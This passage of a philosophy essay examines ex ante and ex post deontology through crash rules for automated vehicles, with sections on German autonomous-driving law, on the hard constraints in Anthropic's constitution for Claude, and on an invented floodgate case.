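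The sum of *s* − *k* over everyone is the number of lives the rule saves on average. A rule that saves lives overall must therefore be good for somebody, but it can be bad for many people. If everyone is equally likely to end up in each position, as after the shuffle, *s* and *k* are the same for all, and any rule that saves lives overall is good for each person. This equal exposure is sufficient for the ex ante argument but not necessary, because ex ante Pareto requires only that everyone's prospect improve. The Commission's condition, "in equal measure", is therefore stricter than the argument needs, and real traffic is unlikely to meet it.

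An invented example shows how the argument can fail. A region has one million car users who never walk near traffic and one million pedestrians who never use cars. Everyone within each group faces the same risks. Over ten years, 110 unavoidable crashes occur. In 90 of them, staying in lane kills two car users and swerving kills one pedestrian. In the other 20, staying in lane kills two pedestrians and swerving kills one car user.

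| Rule | Car users killed | Pedestrians killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Minimize deaths | 20 | 90 | 110 |

Minimizing deaths halves the total but raises each pedestrian's risk from 40 to 90 in a million. Neither rule gives everyone a better prospect, so ex ante Pareto does not rank them. The pedestrians are in the same position as Thomson's Beam Fitters.

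The result changes if people both walk and travel by car. Suppose a person has a share *d* of a car user's exposure and a share 1 − *d* of a pedestrian's. Minimizing deaths lowers that person's risk by 160*d* − 50(1 − *d*) in a million, which is positive only if *d* is more than about 0.24. Someone who splits their exposure equally gets a reduction of 55 in a million, but someone who rarely gets into a car still faces a higher risk.

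Comparing automated cars with human drivers does not avoid this result. The Commission would license automated driving only if it were expected to do less harm than human driving. If human drivers would have killed 1,000 people in each group, automated cars make everyone safer under either rule. This is a good argument for having the cars, but pedestrians can still ask why the manufacturers chose the rule that gives them a risk of 90 in a million when the other rule would have given them 40.

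Mahtani's problem about descriptions also arises here. Suppose the programmers have a list of all two million names but don't know who drives. For each name on the list, minimizing deaths cuts the risk from 110 to 55 in a million, so the rule seems to be in everyone's interest. But all the pedestrians know they are pedestrians and would reject it. As with the strangers in glass suitcases, better odds for each name on a list are not enough to justify the rule to each person.

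The Commission's rules also protect some of these people, because those who take part in creating traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Pedestrians on the sidewalk are presumably not involved, though the case of someone crossing the road is less clear. If all the pedestrians in the example count as uninvolved, the rule forbids the 90 swerves that would each kill one of them to save two car users.

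This makes sense when pedestrians bear a risk for other people's benefit. But suppose that everyone in the region spends half their time walking and half in cars, and is exposed to the risks of each accordingly. If cars may make only the other 20 swerves, 200 people die instead of 110, and each person's risk is 100 in a million instead of 55. The rule about uninvolved people then works as ex post deontologists think constraints should. The Commission's argument about equal risk points toward ex ante deontology, so its report contains both views.

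### What German law requires

Germany's parliament passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. In the reasons printed with the bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the government explained that the rules on accident avoidance follow the Commission's main findings. The law doesn't settle individual dilemmas because the government thought any list of them would be incomplete, and preferred general limits on how companies program the cars.

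Section 1e of the road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), sets those limits (official text from Gesetze im Internet, as amended in May 2026). An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to different legally protected interests is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of those interests and give human life the highest priority. If the only choice is between endangering different people's lives, it may not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics. In its stated reasons, the government gave age, sex, and physical or mental condition as examples of such characteristics.

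The section on accident avoidance doesn't expressly require, permit or prohibit counting victims. The duty to reduce harm seems to favor hitting one person over two, but according to the government's reasons, rules about dilemmas must also respect human dignity and the right to life under the constitution. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg 2019) describes a dignity-based objection that letting algorithms decide about life and death could look like approval of the idea that lives have unequal worth. A rule that counts each person as one does not treat anyone's life as worth less than another's. The more serious worry is that it treats people as interchangeable quantities, and it would still do so even if it improved everyone's odds.

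In May 2026, the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) reviewed the law on autonomous driving in *Autonomes Fahren*. Since 2017, German law has let drivers hand control to a system that can prompt them to take it back. A 2021 law allows driverless vehicles, but only in areas that the authorities have approved, and a 2022 ordinance sets out the details. European approval for driverless vehicles covers only small series of up to 1,500 a year, and few are on German roads. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering the kind of system allowed since 2017 because of high costs and weak demand, although some German manufacturers planned to introduce robotaxis that year.

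### Rules on an AI system's own acts

Self-driving cars have a narrow task, so programmers can list the kinds of crash they expect. Developers of general AI systems can foresee much less of what their systems will do, and some also impose rules about particular acts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on its vision for Claude.

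Most of the document asks for judgment rather than obedience to fixed rules. When Anthropic announced it, the company said it uses "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviors that Claude should never engage in. Such rules can make a model more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, but Anthropic acknowledges that they can also work badly in unanticipated situations or when a model follows them too rigidly. The hard constraints limit what Claude itself may do, so they are side constraints in Nozick's sense.

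In other parts of the constitution, Anthropic lists factors that affect how much a possible harm matters, including its probability, how many people it affects, whether anyone consented, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only help someone else cause it. Anthropic also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, since it can have bad effects too. A system that follows this guidance treats causing harm directly as worse than helping someone else cause it, but not as absolutely forbidden, and still compares it with the harm of doing nothing.

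Honesty falls in between, since it is not a hard constraint but Anthropic wants it to function as something very similar. Anthropic tells Claude not to tell even white lies, partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Here everyone's interests in advance support the rule, because each user may be better off with a system that never tells white lies, even if one might be best for the person who hears it. In the suitcase case, everyone's prospects improve if the agent breaks the rule.

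The constitution gives a different reason for keeping Claude's ethics within the hard constraints. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says its main worry is that it will fail to give Claude good enough values. One can extend this worry into an ex ante argument that Anthropic does not make. Suppose a system sometimes judges that breaking a rule would be better for everyone, and is right with probability *r*. Let *b* be the benefit to each person when it is right and *h* the harm to each when it is wrong. Breaking the rule in such cases improves everyone's prospects only if *rb* > (1 − *r*)*h*, which means *r* > *h*/(*b* + *h*). If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct exception does good, the system has to be right more than 99 percent of the time.

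A rule without exceptions may therefore give everyone the best prospect, even if it sometimes leads to a worse result. Deception is also a danger. Anthropic warns that people will make false claims about their identity or intentions to get Claude to do harmful things, and someone could also invent a case in which everyone would gain from a killing. But this defense justifies the constraint as a safeguard against error. It would not show that pushing is wrong in Opaque Footbridge, where the agent knows the odds and has made no mistake, and it would weaken as developers found better ways to check a system's judgment.

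In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that an advanced system governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, and that developers should favor safety when it conflicts with moral alignment. If he is right, whether a rule makes a system safer is a separate question from whether it is morally correct. Kowalczyk's arguments concern moral correctness, so a developer could accept them and still have good reasons to keep hard constraints.

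People can judge such a policy in advance only if they know what it is. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits the constitution with making a meaningful contribution to transparency, though he thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful. He mentions its hard constraints, ranked priorities, and strong and weak duties. The Commission similarly wanted guidance on programming automated vehicles to be public and open to independent review. Publishing a rule lets people object before they learn how it will affect them, though it doesn't amount to their consent.

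### When the system learns who is affected

None of the philosophers developed the three positions for machines, but another invented case can illustrate how they would apply. An automated system controls a floodgate above three houses, where A, B and C each live alone. Unless the system diverts the water, a surge tomorrow will kill the people in two of the houses. The wind will determine which house it misses, with an equal chance for each. The system can divert all the water to that house, killing one person and saving two. The operator must decide tonight whether to install a rule that diverts the water, but sensors won't show which house the surge would miss until morning.

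With the rule, each person has a 1/3 chance of death, compared with 2/3 without it. The wind has not yet determined the outcome, so these chances are objective and don't depend on how we describe the people. We also assume that the constraint applies to diverting the water, though someone who agrees with Thomson's earlier view of the trolley might deny that it does.

| Position | Tonight | In the morning, when the operator knows the surge would miss A | Dominance problem |
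|---|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Install the rule | Divert the water | None |
| Ex ante deontology | Install the rule | Do not divert, if there is still a choice | A dominated course of action in some cases with several decisions |
| Ex post deontology | Do not install the rule | Do not divert | A stochastically dominated prospect for each person, and a dominated course of action in cases like the Timer Case |

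None of the three positions violates state-by-state dominance, because diverting the water is bad for one person and good for two whichever house the surge would miss.

The permissivist also avoids the other two problems. But she has to defend the decision in the morning, when A may phone the system's operator to ask them not to divert the water.

An ex ante deontologist can avoid that decision if the operator can lock the gate tonight. Everyone then gets the lower risk, and nobody has to choose again after learning that A is the one who will die. This is easier to arrange with a machine than with a person, who can always change her mind.

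But suppose locking the gate would contaminate the survivors' drinking water and make them mildly ill. If she locks it anyway because she expects to refuse in the morning, her course of action is dominated, as in Kowalczyk's Case Two. A designer who left out the sensors to avoid learning who would die would face the same objection if the omission harmed anyone. The German ban on weighing personal characteristics would not excuse the designer, because a system can know where people are without favoring the young over the old.

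The ex post deontologist refuses to install the rule, which leaves each person with the higher risk. As in Opaque Footbridge, this single refusal is not a dominated course of action. Her course of action could be dominated only if she faced linked choices like those in the Timer Case, as she might if engineers could add or withdraw protection for one resident at a time.

The operator could instead program the system to carry out tonight's rule whatever information it later receives. This is resolute choice, and using software makes one objection to it less pressing. Kowalczyk asks how far back we should look for the prospects that justify an act, and an operator can point to the recorded time when she set the rule. But A can reply that he took no part in setting it. If all three residents had agreed to the rule tonight, the operator would have a better answer, though that answer would rely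 on their agreement as well as their odds.

Manufacturers also rarely set a rule permanently. The German Commission thinks they must keep improving their systems and monitor those they have already delivered. Each update is a new decision, and by then accident data may show that pedestrians are worse off under a rule that had seemed good for everyone. An ex ante deontologist could no longer appeal to the pedestrians' prospects to justify keeping it. A permissivist could keep it because it saves more lives, but she would have to tell the pedestrians that it does so while making them worse off.
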